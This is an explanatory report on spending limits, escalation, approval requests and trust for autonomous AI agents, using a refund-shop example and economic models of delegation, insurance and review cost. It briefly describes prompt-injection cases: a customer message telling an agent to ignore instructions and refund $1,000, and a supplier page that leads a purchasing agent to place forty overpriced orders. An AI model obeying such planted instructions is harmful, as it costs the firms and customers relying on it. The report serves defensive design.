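# Limits, escalation and trust in autonomous AI agents at scale

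## What are limits and escalation paths, and whose trust is at stake?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal set by a person, for example by running commands, sending messages or making payments. A chatbot can draft a reply to a customer, but an agent can also send it, change the customer's record and move money. Companies use agents for programming, customer service and office administration. Because an agent's mistakes take effect in the world, organisations usually set limits, which restrict what the agent can do, and escalation paths, which pass decisions beyond its authority to a named person.

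An agent's autonomy is the share and kind of actions it takes without a person approving them first. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, describes four levels of autonomy. At the first, a person reviews every action. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, and at the third, only at critical ones, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, a person only observes. The framework distinguishes autonomy from "action-space", the range of things an agent's tools and permissions allow it to do. An agent that can only read files, for example, may pose little risk even if it works alone all day.

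### The safeguards in one shop

Suppose an online shop has an agent handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's email, looks up the order, checks the claim against the returns policy, and pays if the claim is valid. The shop gets 200 requests a day, averaging €30 each.

A limit is a rule, enforced outside the agent, on what it may touch, spend or do. Here the payment system rejects any refund above €100 that no person has approved, and any refund, approved or not, that would take the day's total past €8,000. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* illustrates its protections with a customer message telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and refund $1,000. If the ceiling is only in the agent's instructions, a message like that might get the agent to ignore it. A ceiling in the payment system holds even then. IMDA prefers this kind of control for the same reason, and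 describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company. The human resources director sets a ceiling on the agent's bank transfers before each run, and hardware outside the agent blocks any transfer that would exceed it.

The spending limit caps the size of a loss but does little to reduce how often the agent is wrong. A fraudulent €90 claim is under the limit, so the refund goes through. This is a missed action, meaning a harmful or unauthorised action that a safeguard lets through. A genuine €140 claim for a broken coffee machine is over the limit. If the system refuses that refund outright, it makes a false block, meaning that a safeguard stops a harmless action.

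The shop can reduce the harm from false blocks with approval requests, in which the agent pauses and asks a person to allow a specific action. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the model can still decide that an action is needed, but the run halts until someone approves or rejects it. For the coffee machine, the returns manager would see the amount, the order, a photograph of the damage and the customer's earlier claims. IMDA advises keeping such requests short while making the risk clear.

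With a clarifying question, the agent pauses to ask what the person wants. Suppose a customer writes that a lamp doesn't fit and asks the shop to sort it out. The agent has authority both to refund her and to send a larger lamp, so it doesn't need anyone's permission, but it has to ask her which she wants.

Longer jobs call for a checkpoint, a planned point in a task at which a person confirms the work so far. Say a supplier recalls a kettle that 400 customers bought. The agent must find the orders, work out the amounts, write to the buyers and pay them. The shop plans a stop after the list of orders and before any money moves, because an error in the list would spread to every later step. (IMDA uses "checkpoint" more loosely, for any point where an action needs approval.)

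A sandbox is a closed environment where the agent's actions cannot affect other systems. When the shop rewrites its returns policy, it can run the agent on last month's requests with a copy of the database and a dummy payment account. This interrupts nobody and costs almost nothing. But the shop learns little about how fraudsters will adapt to the new policy, since last month's requests predate it.

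An undo is a way to reverse an action the agent has already taken. Refunds need one built in, because money is hard to recover once it reaches a customer's bank, and IMDA counts payments among irreversible actions. The shop could hold every refund for 24 hours so that staff can cancel it, but honest customers would then wait an extra day for their money.

Escalation means that the agent hands a decision to a person, and an approval request is one form of it. OpenAI recommends escalating when the agent fails repeatedly, such as when it still cannot work out what a customer wants after several attempts, and when an action is high-risk, such as a large refund. The escalation path sets who receives the decision, how fast they answer and what happens if nobody does. In the shop, the returns manager answers within two hours, a deputy covers weekends, and a refund stays unpaid if neither replies.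 IMDA likewise recommends denying the action by default when supervisors are unreachable. This protects the shop's money but leaves the customer waiting. If the agent hands over 10 of its 200 daily requests, its escalation rate is 5%.

### Preventing failures and recovering from them

A shop that wanted to prevent every wrong refund would have a person check all 200. The alternative is resilience, the ability of a system to keep working, fail in small ways and recover when something goes wrong. The shop would accept that some refunds will be wrong, keep each one small and reversible, and correct the policy afterwards. This choice predates AI. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky asked whether adding more safety measures makes anyone safer. He accepted prevention for some large-scale harms but thought it was usually better to learn from errors and recover. By that reasoning, a €30 refund and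 the deletion of the whole customer database call for different treatment.

The idea is most developed in resilience engineering, the study of how hospitals, airlines and other risky operations cope with surprises, where it covers more than small losses. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on patient safety, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) distinguish two views of safety. Under Safety-I, an organisation is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, which it achieves by finding the causes of failure and removing them or putting up barriers. Under Safety-II, it is safe when as many things as possible go right. They point out that if one operation in 10,000 fails, safety managers study that one and ignore the other 9,999, which went well largely because people adjusted their work to the conditions. They want organisations to combine the two views.

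A spending limit falls on the Safety-I side of this line. Hollnagel's definition of Safety-I, which Darby (2014), in *Work-As-Done*, quotes in a book review, includes containing the effects of malfunctions as well as eliminating their causes. But Hollnagel (2017) warns that barriers that constrain variability to remove failures also remove successful everyday work. For example, a clerk who refunds a loyal customer one day after the deadline breaks the rules but probably helps the shop.

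In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, treats resilience as the opposite of brittleness, the sudden drop in performance when events push a system past the range it can handle. He uses "graceful extensibility" to mean a system's ability to stretch at the edge of that range by drawing on new resources, relationships and priorities. The danger sign is saturation, when current demands have used up the system's capacity to respond to anything more.

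If a courier strike delayed thousands of parcels, requests to the refund agent could jump from 200 a day to 2,000, and the agent would reach its €8,000 ceiling by mid-morning. Every further claim would go to one returns manager, and the refund service would stop even though each safeguard was working as designed. In Woods's sense, the shop would be resilient if it had a manager with the authority to raise the ceiling for strike-affected orders, colleagues who could leave their own work to help, and someone who saw the queue growing on the first day. Woods (2018) adds in *Resilience is a Verb* that pressure to stick to rules and roles, especially under threat of sanctions, weakens the initiative that such a response depends on.

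The evidence for these claims consists mostly of case studies from emergency departments, space shuttle mission control and internet outages. They are good evidence that people routinely rescue systems in situations the plans don't cover, but they do not measure how much resilience a given safeguard adds or removes. *RAG*, the epilogue to the handbook *Resilience Engineering in Practice*, argues that counting accidents can't measure this either, because resilience is something a system does. A month without problems at the shop, for example, may only mean that no courier went on strike. The epilogue instead looks at a system's abilities to respond, monitor, anticipate and learn.

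Woods (2025) has since applied the argument to AI in *Risks Out-of-Control*. He expects agents to misbehave as people delegate more authority to them, with larger consequences as the agents become more capable. He draws on a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, in which difficulty managing the automation could produce "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control" to the crew. An escalation path also transfers control, and it can fail in the same way, by handing a person the hardest case with little time left.

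### A test for "scalable"

Delegation to agents scales if the work the agents do grows faster than the human time spent supervising them, while losses stay acceptable. To test this, the shop needs three numbers for each period: refunds handled, hours of supervision, and losses. Supervision includes answering the agent, auditing its work and repairing its mistakes. Losses include valid claims that the agent refused. The shop has to set the acceptable level of loss beforehand, because otherwise it could call any loss acceptable.

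At 1,400 refunds a week and a 5% escalation rate, staff receive 70 escalations. If each takes six minutes, that makes seven hours, and a weekly audit adds five more. In general,

H = F + e × m × W

where H is supervision time, F the fixed part, e the escalation rate, m the time per escalation and W the number of refunds. When W doubles, H rises from 12 hours to 19, or 58%, and the shop passes this half of the test. Two more doublings raise H by 74% and then 85%. As the audit shrinks in proportion, supervision time approaches the same growth rate as the work, and its cost per refund never falls below e × m, here 18 seconds. To keep gaining, the shop must escalate less often or decide faster, and either change may let more bad refunds through. That is why the two halves of the test belong together.

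In IMDA's case study of Dayos, a company that automates office software, the company's agent resolves 60% of internal IT tickets without an engineer, subject to an audit every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before the agent acts, and the agent does not touch the riskiest 10%. This surely saves labour over handling every ticket by hand. But if the mix stays fixed, doubling the number of tickets also doubles the number that need an engineer. The arrangement scales well only if the agent is allowed to handle more types of ticket with less oversight as evidence accumulates, or if growth comes mainly from tickets it can already resolve alone, such as password resets.

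### Trust, reliance and three parties

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the agent when they cannot check everything it does. Reliance is what they actually leave to the agent. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people use automated systems, similarly treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, although it classes willingness as an intention, one step closer to behaviour. Reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence and effort, so it can differ from trust. A clerk with sixty requests waiting may approve every one without trusting the agent, while a colleague who trusts it may still do refunds by hand because entering the case takes longer.

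Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's actual reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew didn't step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. They also describe paper mills where some operators distrusted automated controllers and lost much of the benefit by rejecting them. Trust can also match an agent's average reliability but not its reliability on each type of task. If the refund agent gets 99% of damaged-parcel claims right but only 80% of warranty disputes, a clerk who gives both the same quick check spends too long on the parcels and misses errors in the disputes.

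Reliance is easier to observe than trust, but it is also easy to misread. IMDA suggests tracking how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. If a returns manager approves 98 of an agent's 100 requests, the agent may be excellent, or she may have stopped reading them. The shop can find out only by checking a sample of what she approved.

The trust of three parties is at stake. The organisation decides how much authority to grant the agent and sees totals such as refunds paid, fraud and hours. The person using the agent, here the clerk or returns manager, sees the interruptions and may take the blame for a bad approval. The outsider, here the customer, sees a single case and did not choose to deal with an agent. IMDA makes a related distinction. It recommends training for staff who build agents into their work, and says that people who only interact with agents should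 know they are doing so and have a human contact for complaints.

The same safeguard can raise one person's trust in the agent and lower another's. The €100 ceiling reassures the shop's owner, but it gives the returns manager more requests to answer and leaves the customer with the broken coffee machine waiting over a weekend. An agent that refuses valid claims may even make the shop's accounts look better for a while, so the owner comes to trust it more while customers trust it less. The customer's reliance on the agent is little evidence that she trusts it, since she may have no other way to get her money back.

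### The two positions

On one view, safeguards make it safe to delegate more. An owner who cannot rule out a ruinous mistake will keep refunds in human hands, even if the agent usually performs well. The owner can let the agent start once a ceiling limits the loss, most errors can be undone and a named person handles unusual cases. This is also the core of the economic case for limits. IMDA expects organisations that manage the risks properly to adopt agents "with greater confidence". On this view, many of the stops are temporary. OpenAI recommends human oversight of large refunds and other high-risk actions until confidence in the agent's reliability grows, and each correct refund adds to the evidence for raising the ceiling.

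The opposing view is that safeguards reduce the autonomy they are meant to protect. The shop bought an agent to save its staff time, but every approval request takes some of that time back and makes someone leave other work to piece together a stranger's complaint. More agents send more requests, and staff tire of being asked, so they answer more slowly or less carefully. IMDA itself grants that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". On this view, limits that need no human approval are also a problem because they block good refunds that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, and customers who wait three days for €140 will be unhappy even if the shop's controls worked.

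## Why might firm limits lead an organisation to delegate more?

A manager who does not know how much an agent's worst mistake could cost has good reason to refuse a new use for it, even if the agent gets nearly everything right. A firm limit sets a maximum for that loss. The finance department can then set money aside for it, or an insurer can quote a price to cover it, and the manager can approve a use she would otherwise have turned down. The organisation therefore delegates more than it would without the limit, even though the agent has less freedom.

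The usual comparison is with the brakes of a car. Schumpeter (1950), in *Creative Destruction*, part of a book first published in 1942, wrote that cars go faster than they otherwise would "because they are provided with brakes". He was defending big businesses' price agreements and restrictions of output, which most economists condemned. He argued that firms investing for the long term needed some protection in markets that new products might soon overturn, and that these practices did not differ fundamentally from patents, temporary trade secrets and long contracts, which most economists accepted. He conceded that the net effect depended on circumstances, and that cartels everywhere might "sabotage all progress".

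The comparison is loose, because a driver decides when to brake, whereas a spending limit stops the agent whether or not anyone wants it to. Price agreements also protect the investor partly at the buyer's expense, much as the refund ceiling protects the shop's owner while the customer with the broken coffee machine waits. Still, companies now use the same reasoning to sell controls for agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises customers "the confidence to scale intelligent agents".

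### A capped loss in numbers

Take a task that earns $30 each time an agent does it, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error that costs $50,000. Errors cost $50 per task on average, so the firm loses $20 per task and a sensible manager refuses. Now the firm adds a limit that caps the cost of any error at $5,000. The agent hands the 4% of tasks that would exceed the limit to a person, who costs $40 each time and makes no such error. The average result becomes

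30 − 0.96 × (0.001 × 5,000) − 0.04 × 40 = 30 − 4.80 − 1.60 = $23.60

If e is the escalation rate, the gain per task is 25 − 35e dollars, because each escalation costs $40 and avoids an expected error cost of $5. The gain falls to zero when e reaches 5/7, or about 71%.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the cap. With escalation but no cap, the result would be −20 + 10e, so the firm would still lose $10 per task even if a person handled every one. Escalation is needed in this example because the cap leaves some work that the agent can't do. The cap does not have to be tight, since at a 4% escalation rate the firm breaks even with a cap of about $29,600.

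The limit also makes a year's losses much easier to plan for, as the figures for 10,000 tasks show:

| | No limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Average cost of errors | $500,000 | $48,000 |
| Cost of escalations | $0 | $16,000 |
| Average result | −$200,000 | +$236,000 |
| Result in a bad year with 20 errors | −$700,000 | +$184,000 |

This matters even for tasks that are profitable on average. If the error were half as likely, the task would earn $5 on average without a limit, but one early mistake would cost as much as the average profit on 10,000 tasks, which a small firm might not survive.

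The example assumes that escalated tasks still earn their $30, that the limit holds when something goes wrong, and that errors are independent. If a faulty update makes the agent repeat one mistake on 1,000 tasks overnight, a cap of $5,000 per error allows a loss of $5 million. The firm therefore also needs a cap on the total, like the refund shop's €8,000 a day.

### What delegation theory adds

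Economists have studied the balance between freedom and control in a line of research that Bengt Holmström began in 1984. In these models, a principal has the right to decide, but an agent knows more and wants something slightly different. The principal cannot use bonuses to steer the agent. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) analyse which decisions the principal should permit when the agent will pick its favourite among them. They show that when the two sides' preferences are close enough, the principal does best to permit a single unbroken range of decisions and let the agent choose freely within it. The model suits AI agents well because nobody can pay them a bonus for good judgement.

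A simple example shows when the bounds matter. Suppose the right refund is equally likely to be any amount from €0 to €100. The agent can work out the right amount from the customer's evidence and the owner can't, but the agent always wants to pay b euros too much. The owner's loss is the square of the error, so large errors weigh more. If the owner pays everyone €50, the average loss is 833. If the agent decides freely, the loss is b². If the owner sets a ceiling, the best one is 100 − b, and the average loss falls to b² − b³/75.

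If an agent overpays by €10, the loss is 100 without a ceiling and 87 with one. The owner would delegate either way, so the ceiling hardly matters. If the agent overpays by €40, the loss is 1,600, almost twice that of the flat payment, and the owner would rather not use the agent. A ceiling of €60 cuts the loss to 747, which is less than that of the flat payment, so the owner delegates. A ceiling reverses the decision for any overpayment between about €29 and €50. Above €50, no ceiling makes the agent worth using. In this model, then, limits lead to more delegation only when the agent overpays noticeably but is still useful. Real agents also make erratic errors, which a steady bias doesn't capture, and a ceiling can matter more for those.

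Could the owner keep control by approving everything instead? Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, give a reason to doubt it. They separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, the principal learns the facts of a case with probability E and then picks the option that is best for her, worth B. Otherwise she depends on the agent, who knows the facts with probability e and proposes its own favourite, worth αB to her on average. The closer α is to 1, the more the two sides' interests agree. Her expected payoff is

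E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of learning the facts

If B is $100, e is 0.9 and α is 0.8, the principal gets $72 by signing whatever the agent proposes. Learning the facts herself can add at most $28, minus the value of her time. An overloaded principal will therefore sign many proposals she knows little about, including some bad ones, and real authority passes to the agent. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that choose which options managers see. A limit avoids this problem because it holds no matter how little the manager knows about the case.

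Aghion and Tirole's argument about initiative applies less well to AI agents. They argue that subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when the boss cannot overrule them, and they treat this initiative as a main benefit of delegation. But a refund agent doesn't try less hard because a manager rejected its last proposal. The case for giving AI agents freedom within bounds therefore has to rest on the principal's limited time and on information she lacks.

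The agent must also be able to do useful work within its limits. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that a capable agent with somewhat different aims can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned one that can do little. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), which covers agents that pay each other, sets the goal as "maximum safely delegable economic action, not maximum machine discretion". By that standard, a limit that blocks most useful work has failed even if nothing goes wrong.

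### Limits as a condition for insurance and legal use

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes an insurance premium with two parts: the expected loss plus a mark-up, and a charge for extreme outcomes equal to λ times the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For the $50,000 task without a limit, that worst-case average is $1,000. With no mark-up and λ at 0.1, the premium is $50 + $100 = $150, on a task that earns $30. With the limit, the premium drops to $14.40, and the firm keeps $14 per task after paying for escalations. Insurance alone would not have made the task profitable, because it only transfers the loss to someone else for a price.

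Xu and colleagues then simulated 25,000 agent tasks to estimate what share would be worth insuring, with and without controls such as human review and sandboxes. When extreme losses were expensive to cover (λ = 1), controls raised the share from 51.5% to 67.5%. When extreme losses carried no extra charge (λ = 0), controls lowered the share from 100% to 91.6% because they added more cost than they saved. On 1,000 records of real coding agents, the changes were much smaller, with a rise from 83.6% to 83.9% at λ = 1 and a fall from 100% to 98.4% at λ = 0. The researchers estimated losses from public incidents because no history of settled claims for agents exists yet, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The results support the brakes argument where rare disasters are expensive to insure and count against it where they are cheap to insure. In Fierce Network's *AI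 governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI*, an analyst at the research firm Gartner warns that firms that apply the same controls to every agent over-restrict the simple ones and under-restrict the more autonomous ones.

An insurer also needs limits to estimate the loss. Xu and colleagues argue that it can price an agent only in a defined role, with fixed tasks and permissions, because past cases would otherwise not resemble future ones. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that insurers also need data from the agent's operation, since tables of past claims adjust too slowly to keep up with changes in agents. The paper calls further scaling "economically premature" where automated work cannot support the liability it creates.

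For now, many firms will have to budget for the capped loss themselves. According to Xu and colleagues, cyber and software insurance policies mainly cover data breaches, outages and professional errors rather than an agent's own actions, and providers often disclaim responsibility for the damage those actions cause. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that unsettled liability is already restricting use. Banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts, and one company has warned that it may face claims over its agents' actions even where the customer supervised them.

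Some limits are also becoming a legal duty. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The EU postponed the original date of August 2026. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, and it wouldn't cover the refund agent. But a company that wants an agent to rank job applicants will need these controls however reliable the agent is.

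### Do organisations with clearer limits deploy more agents?

If the argument is right, managers should be holding back agents because they lack control over them, and many say they are. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026, and nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk concerns as the main barrier to scaling agents. But the respondents were responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment, so they were more likely than most to see the problem that way. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) covers 501 US business and technology leaders whose organisations were at least piloting agents, and 70% did not feel they could trust and govern agents. However, 72% lacked unified data and 67% found integration too costly and complex, so better limits would remove only one of several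 obstacles.

Two larger data sets link controls to deployment directly. IBM's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives in early 2026 and scored their governance of agents on seven features, including access controls, monitoring and ways to override an agent or reverse its actions. Organisations with controls built into their systems ran 16 times as many agents as those that relied on manual governance. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) draws on usage records, rather than survey answers, from more than 20,000 of the data company's customers. Customers that used AI governance tools put over 12 times as many AI projects into production as those that did not.

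Both companies sell governance software, and neither multiple is a good estimate of the effect of limits. The most obvious alternative explanation is size. IBM's sample ranges from organisations with 250 employees to ones with 800,000, and larger companies tend to have both more agents and more elaborate controls. Databricks' customers range from startups to some of the world's largest companies, and the company describes no adjustment for size. Independent data make this explanation plausible. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which links ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to company finances, finds that adoption among US public companies is concentrated in firms that are larger, are more valuable and spend more on research. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that technology firms with more employees, and with a higher market value relative to their assets, use AI in more advanced ways.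 McKinsey's finding that firms spending $25 million or more on responsible AI get more value from AI has the same weakness, since few small firms could spend that much.

Causation may also run the other way, with deployment leading firms to adopt governance tools. A firm with thirty AI projects in production needs something like AI Gateway, a Databricks governance product that sets guardrails and usage limits, while a firm with one pilot may not. Databricks' product director told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the results should be broadly meaningful, but the outlet notes that they cannot be statistically projected to businesses in general.

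IBM's score also mixes limits with things like clear ownership and monitoring, so even if better governance caused more deployment, limits might not be the reason. In another comparison, organisations that combined built-in governance with flexible infrastructure and disciplined investment ran 2.6 times as many agents. That is far below 16 times, which suggests that the larger figure comes from comparing opposite ends of the scale. IBM warns that its results are associations and do not prove causation.

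Surveys also show that many firms start delegating to agents without waiting for good limits. In a separate survey of 3,235 leaders in 24 countries, Deloitte found that only 21% had a mature governance model for agents. In IBM's survey, 77% of organisations reported that AI adoption was outpacing their governance, and more than two-thirds of technology chiefs said that business units bypassed the IT department to adopt AI. Channel Insider's *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* reports that 59.5% of 200 leaders surveyed at large US and Canadian companies said they already ran agents autonomously in production. The samples differ too much for direct comparison. For firms that start without mature controls, limits may affect the size of their losses more than their decision to delegate.

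Deloitte also reports that the companies having the most success with agents start with lower-risk uses and build governance as they grow. If so, limits and deployment rise together, but this doesn't show which causes the other. A company could test this by giving a randomly chosen half of its departments a hard spending cap for agents, then counting how many new uses each half approves over the next six months. The surveys alone show fairly well that lack of control makes managers hesitate, but not how many more agents they would approve if they had it.

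### Would protected firms take more risks?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people who feel protected take more risks. He studied US rules requiring safety devices in cars and concluded that the rules had not reduced total road deaths. In his account, drivers responded by driving less carefully, and some of the deaths shifted from people in cars to pedestrians.

Later evidence is mixed. In a Munich taxi fleet in the 1980s, researchers found that drivers of cabs with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively than drivers of cabs without them, and had no fewer accidents. But a 2003 study of US seat-belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced deaths, although by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive carelessly. So people sometimes offset part of their protection by taking more risks, but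 Peltzman's finding that they offset all of it does not hold in general.

Under the brakes argument, the cap is meant to make firms delegate more, so they should be expected to do so once it protects them. If the firm in the example goes from 10,000 tasks to 100,000, errors will cost it $480,000 a year on average, nearly as much as errors on 10,000 tasks would have cost without a limit. The cap has still worked, because the firm now earns $23.60 on each task.

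The response is more worrying if the firm also becomes careless. Suppose it tests less because it expects the cap to contain any mistake. The error rate could rise from 1 to 5.9 per 1,000 tasks before the firm lost money, so its owner would have little financial reason to notice. Customers, like Peltzman's pedestrians, would be harmed. They would face almost six times as many errors, and the cap does not help a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses.

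The limited evidence on agents suggests that extra delegation does not completely offset the safety gained from firm limits. In IBM's survey, organisations with weak governance had more incidents as they added agents, while incident rates stayed fairly flat where governance was strong. But organisations choose their own governance and report their own incidents, so careful firms could produce the same pattern even if the controls had no effect.

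Insurers usually discourage carelessness by leaving part of each loss with the customer, and Xu and colleagues include this in their model contract. With a $1,000 deductible and a 20% share of the rest, a firm pays $1,800 of a $5,000 loss. A company can do the same internally by charging losses below the cap to the department that asked for the agent. It should also track the number of errors separately from their cost, because a good cap keeps the cost low even as the agent gets worse.

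## When is asking a person worth what it costs?

Hard limits settle some decisions in advance, but most of an agent's actions fall within them, and the organisation still has to choose which of those a person should check. A check is worthwhile when the errors it prevents would do more harm than stopping the agent. That depends on how disruptive a stop is, how harmful an error would be and how likely the agent is to be right.

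### What a stop costs

The reviewer's time is the easiest cost to measure. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which covers content moderation, multiplies total review time by the reviewers' hourly rate. If the returns manager at the refund shop costs €20 an hour, each six-minute review costs €2.

A request also breaks her concentration. If it arrives while she is doing the monthly accounts and she needs ten minutes to find her place again, the interruption adds €3.33, more than the cost of the review itself. *Learning and Reasoning About Interruption*, from Microsoft, presents methods for estimating the cost of interruptions from data. She could answer every request at four o'clock and lose her place only once, but customers who wrote in the morning would have to wait until then.

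Meanwhile the agent waits too. This matters little if it can turn to the next claim, but a programming agent that needs an answer before it can continue may leave a whole afternoon's work undone. Delay does more harm when there is a deadline. If a supplier's discount ends at six and an answer takes an hour, the agent can safely ask at noon but will miss the discount if it asks at half past five.

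The shop bears all of this whether or not the agent was right, so it gets nothing in return when the agent asks about an action it would have got right anyway.

### Weighing the stop against the error

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) bases the choice on the expected benefits and drawbacks of each option. Horvitz's program LookOut read the email a user had open in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It then opened her calendar, asked her first or did nothing, depending on which option had the highest expected value.

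Suppose the right choice between opening the calendar and doing nothing is worth 1, the wrong choice is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.8 whether or not she wants the calendar. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that she wants it is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 80%, and open the calendar if it is above 80%. If she is busy and asking is worth only 0.6, LookOut should ask only between 40% and 60%. If asking is worth less than 0.5, LookOut should never ask.

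An agent with a task to finish can rarely do nothing, so it has to choose between acting and asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a threshold for this case. Let p be the probability that the agent is right. Acting alone costs (1 − p) × the cost of an error on average, while asking costs one review. Asking is cheaper when

p < 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost)

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $200, an agent should ask a person when it is less than 99% likely to be right. At 98%, acting alone would cost $4 on average, which is more than the review. At 99.5%, the average falls to $1, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

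The refund shop can use the same rule to check its €100 ceiling. If a review costs €2 and the agent is right about 98% of claims, a review is worth its cost for refunds above €100. If audits later show that the agent is right 99% of the time, the shop could raise the ceiling to €200. It may still want a lower ceiling, because the 98% comes from ordinary claims and is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a customer who has found a way to trick it.

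When a single error would be very costly, the rule comes close to "always ask". If an error costs $20,000, the threshold is 99.99%, and the company would need about 30,000 cases in a row without an error to be reasonably sure that its agent meets it.

Deadlines have the opposite effect. If waiting for an answer would also lose a $20 discount, asking costs $22 and the threshold falls to 89%. An agent that is 95% likely to be right should ask on a normal day but go ahead when the discount is about to expire. A company that builds this into its agent should expect fraudsters to make their requests look urgent.

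### When the reviewer can be wrong

The threshold rule assumes that the person always gives the right answer. Dropping that assumption takes one more term, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju do not include. If the reviewer decides wrongly with probability e, asking costs the review plus e × the cost of an error, so it is cheaper when

p < 1 − e − (review cost ÷ error cost)

The threshold falls by e. In the $2 and $200 example, a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time lowers it from 99% to 94%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a threshold of the same form for an agent that can hand its task to a stronger AI model, replacing 1 − e with the stronger model's chance of being right. A stronger model may cost much less than a person, but using one won't reveal whether the customer with the lamp wants a refund or a larger lamp.

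An agent that is right 96% of the time should therefore not hand a decision to a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, even if her review is free. But this holds only if she decides the case from scratch and is equally reliable on every case. The cases that are hard for the agent may be hard for her too. If she is wrong about 15% of those, the agent should hand one to her only when its own chance of being right is below 84%.

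An approval request works differently, because the reviewer sees what the agent proposes and accepts or rejects it. What matters then is the share of bad proposals she catches, d. If she never rejects a good one, asking is worthwhile when

p < 1 − review cost ÷ (d × error cost)

If she catches half of the bad proposals, the threshold is 98%, so the agent that is right 96% of the time should ask her after all. The threshold falls to 90% if she catches one in ten, and if she catches only one in a hundred, no request is worth the $2 it costs. A company should therefore measure how many bad proposals its reviewers catch before it decides how often to ask them.

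*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the number of escalations grows. In such a model, each extra request makes the answers to other requests slightly worse, so the best threshold for escalating depends on how many requests the agent has already made.

### When errors spread

Some errors affect more than one action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders with that supplier at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Suppose each bad order loses $50 and asking a person to check an order costs $2. If the check prevents only one bad order, it is worth paying for when the chance that the order is sound is below 96%.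 If catching the first bad order prevents the other 39 as well, the check saves $2,000 and the threshold rises to 99.9%.

They turn this into a formula for the average cost per action:

T = r × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

Here r is the cost of a review, a the share of actions that nobody reviews, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action and β a measure of how strongly errors spread through unreviewed work. If errors don't spread, β is zero and the cheapest policy is all or nothing: review everything if h is greater than r, and nothing if it is smaller. If errors do spread, each unreviewed action does more harm when the actions around it are also unreviewed. The cheapest share to leave unreviewed is then

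a = (r − h) ÷ (2 × β × h)

or the nearest end of the scale if this falls outside 0 to 1. With a $2 review and β at 1.5, the value that Darapaneni and colleagues use in their examples, the costs per action are:

| Harm per unreviewed action | Cheapest share left unreviewed | Cost at that share | Cost if people review everything | Cost if people review nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 100% | $1.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
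| $0.60 | 78% | $1.46 | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| $0.80 | 50% | $1.70 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $1.60 | 8% | $1.98 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| $2.50 | 0% | $2.00 | $2.00 | $6.25 |

So it can be cheapest to review only some actions, even when all of them are equally risky. By Darapaneni and colleagues' own formula, full autonomy still pays when the harm is small enough, here $0.50 or less, although they write that it does not once errors spread. The mixed policy saves at most 15% over the better of the two extremes, reviewing everything or reviewing nothing, and it does so at a harm of $0.80. Choosing the wrong extreme is a much bigger mistake, since reviewing nothing at a harm of $1.60 doubles the cost.

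This is a conceptual model. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated its parameters, and they suggest logging an agent's actions for a week to get rough values. The model also treats all actions as equally risky, so it can't be used to choose which ones to review. Under the threshold rule, people should review the actions where the agent is least likely to be right or where an error would cost the most. A company that chooses its reviews this way should save more than the table suggests.

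This calculation doesn't apply to some decisions. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of decisions with legal effects on a person, which may need human involvement under EU data protection law even if asking would otherwise not be worthwhile.

### What models do when they have to choose

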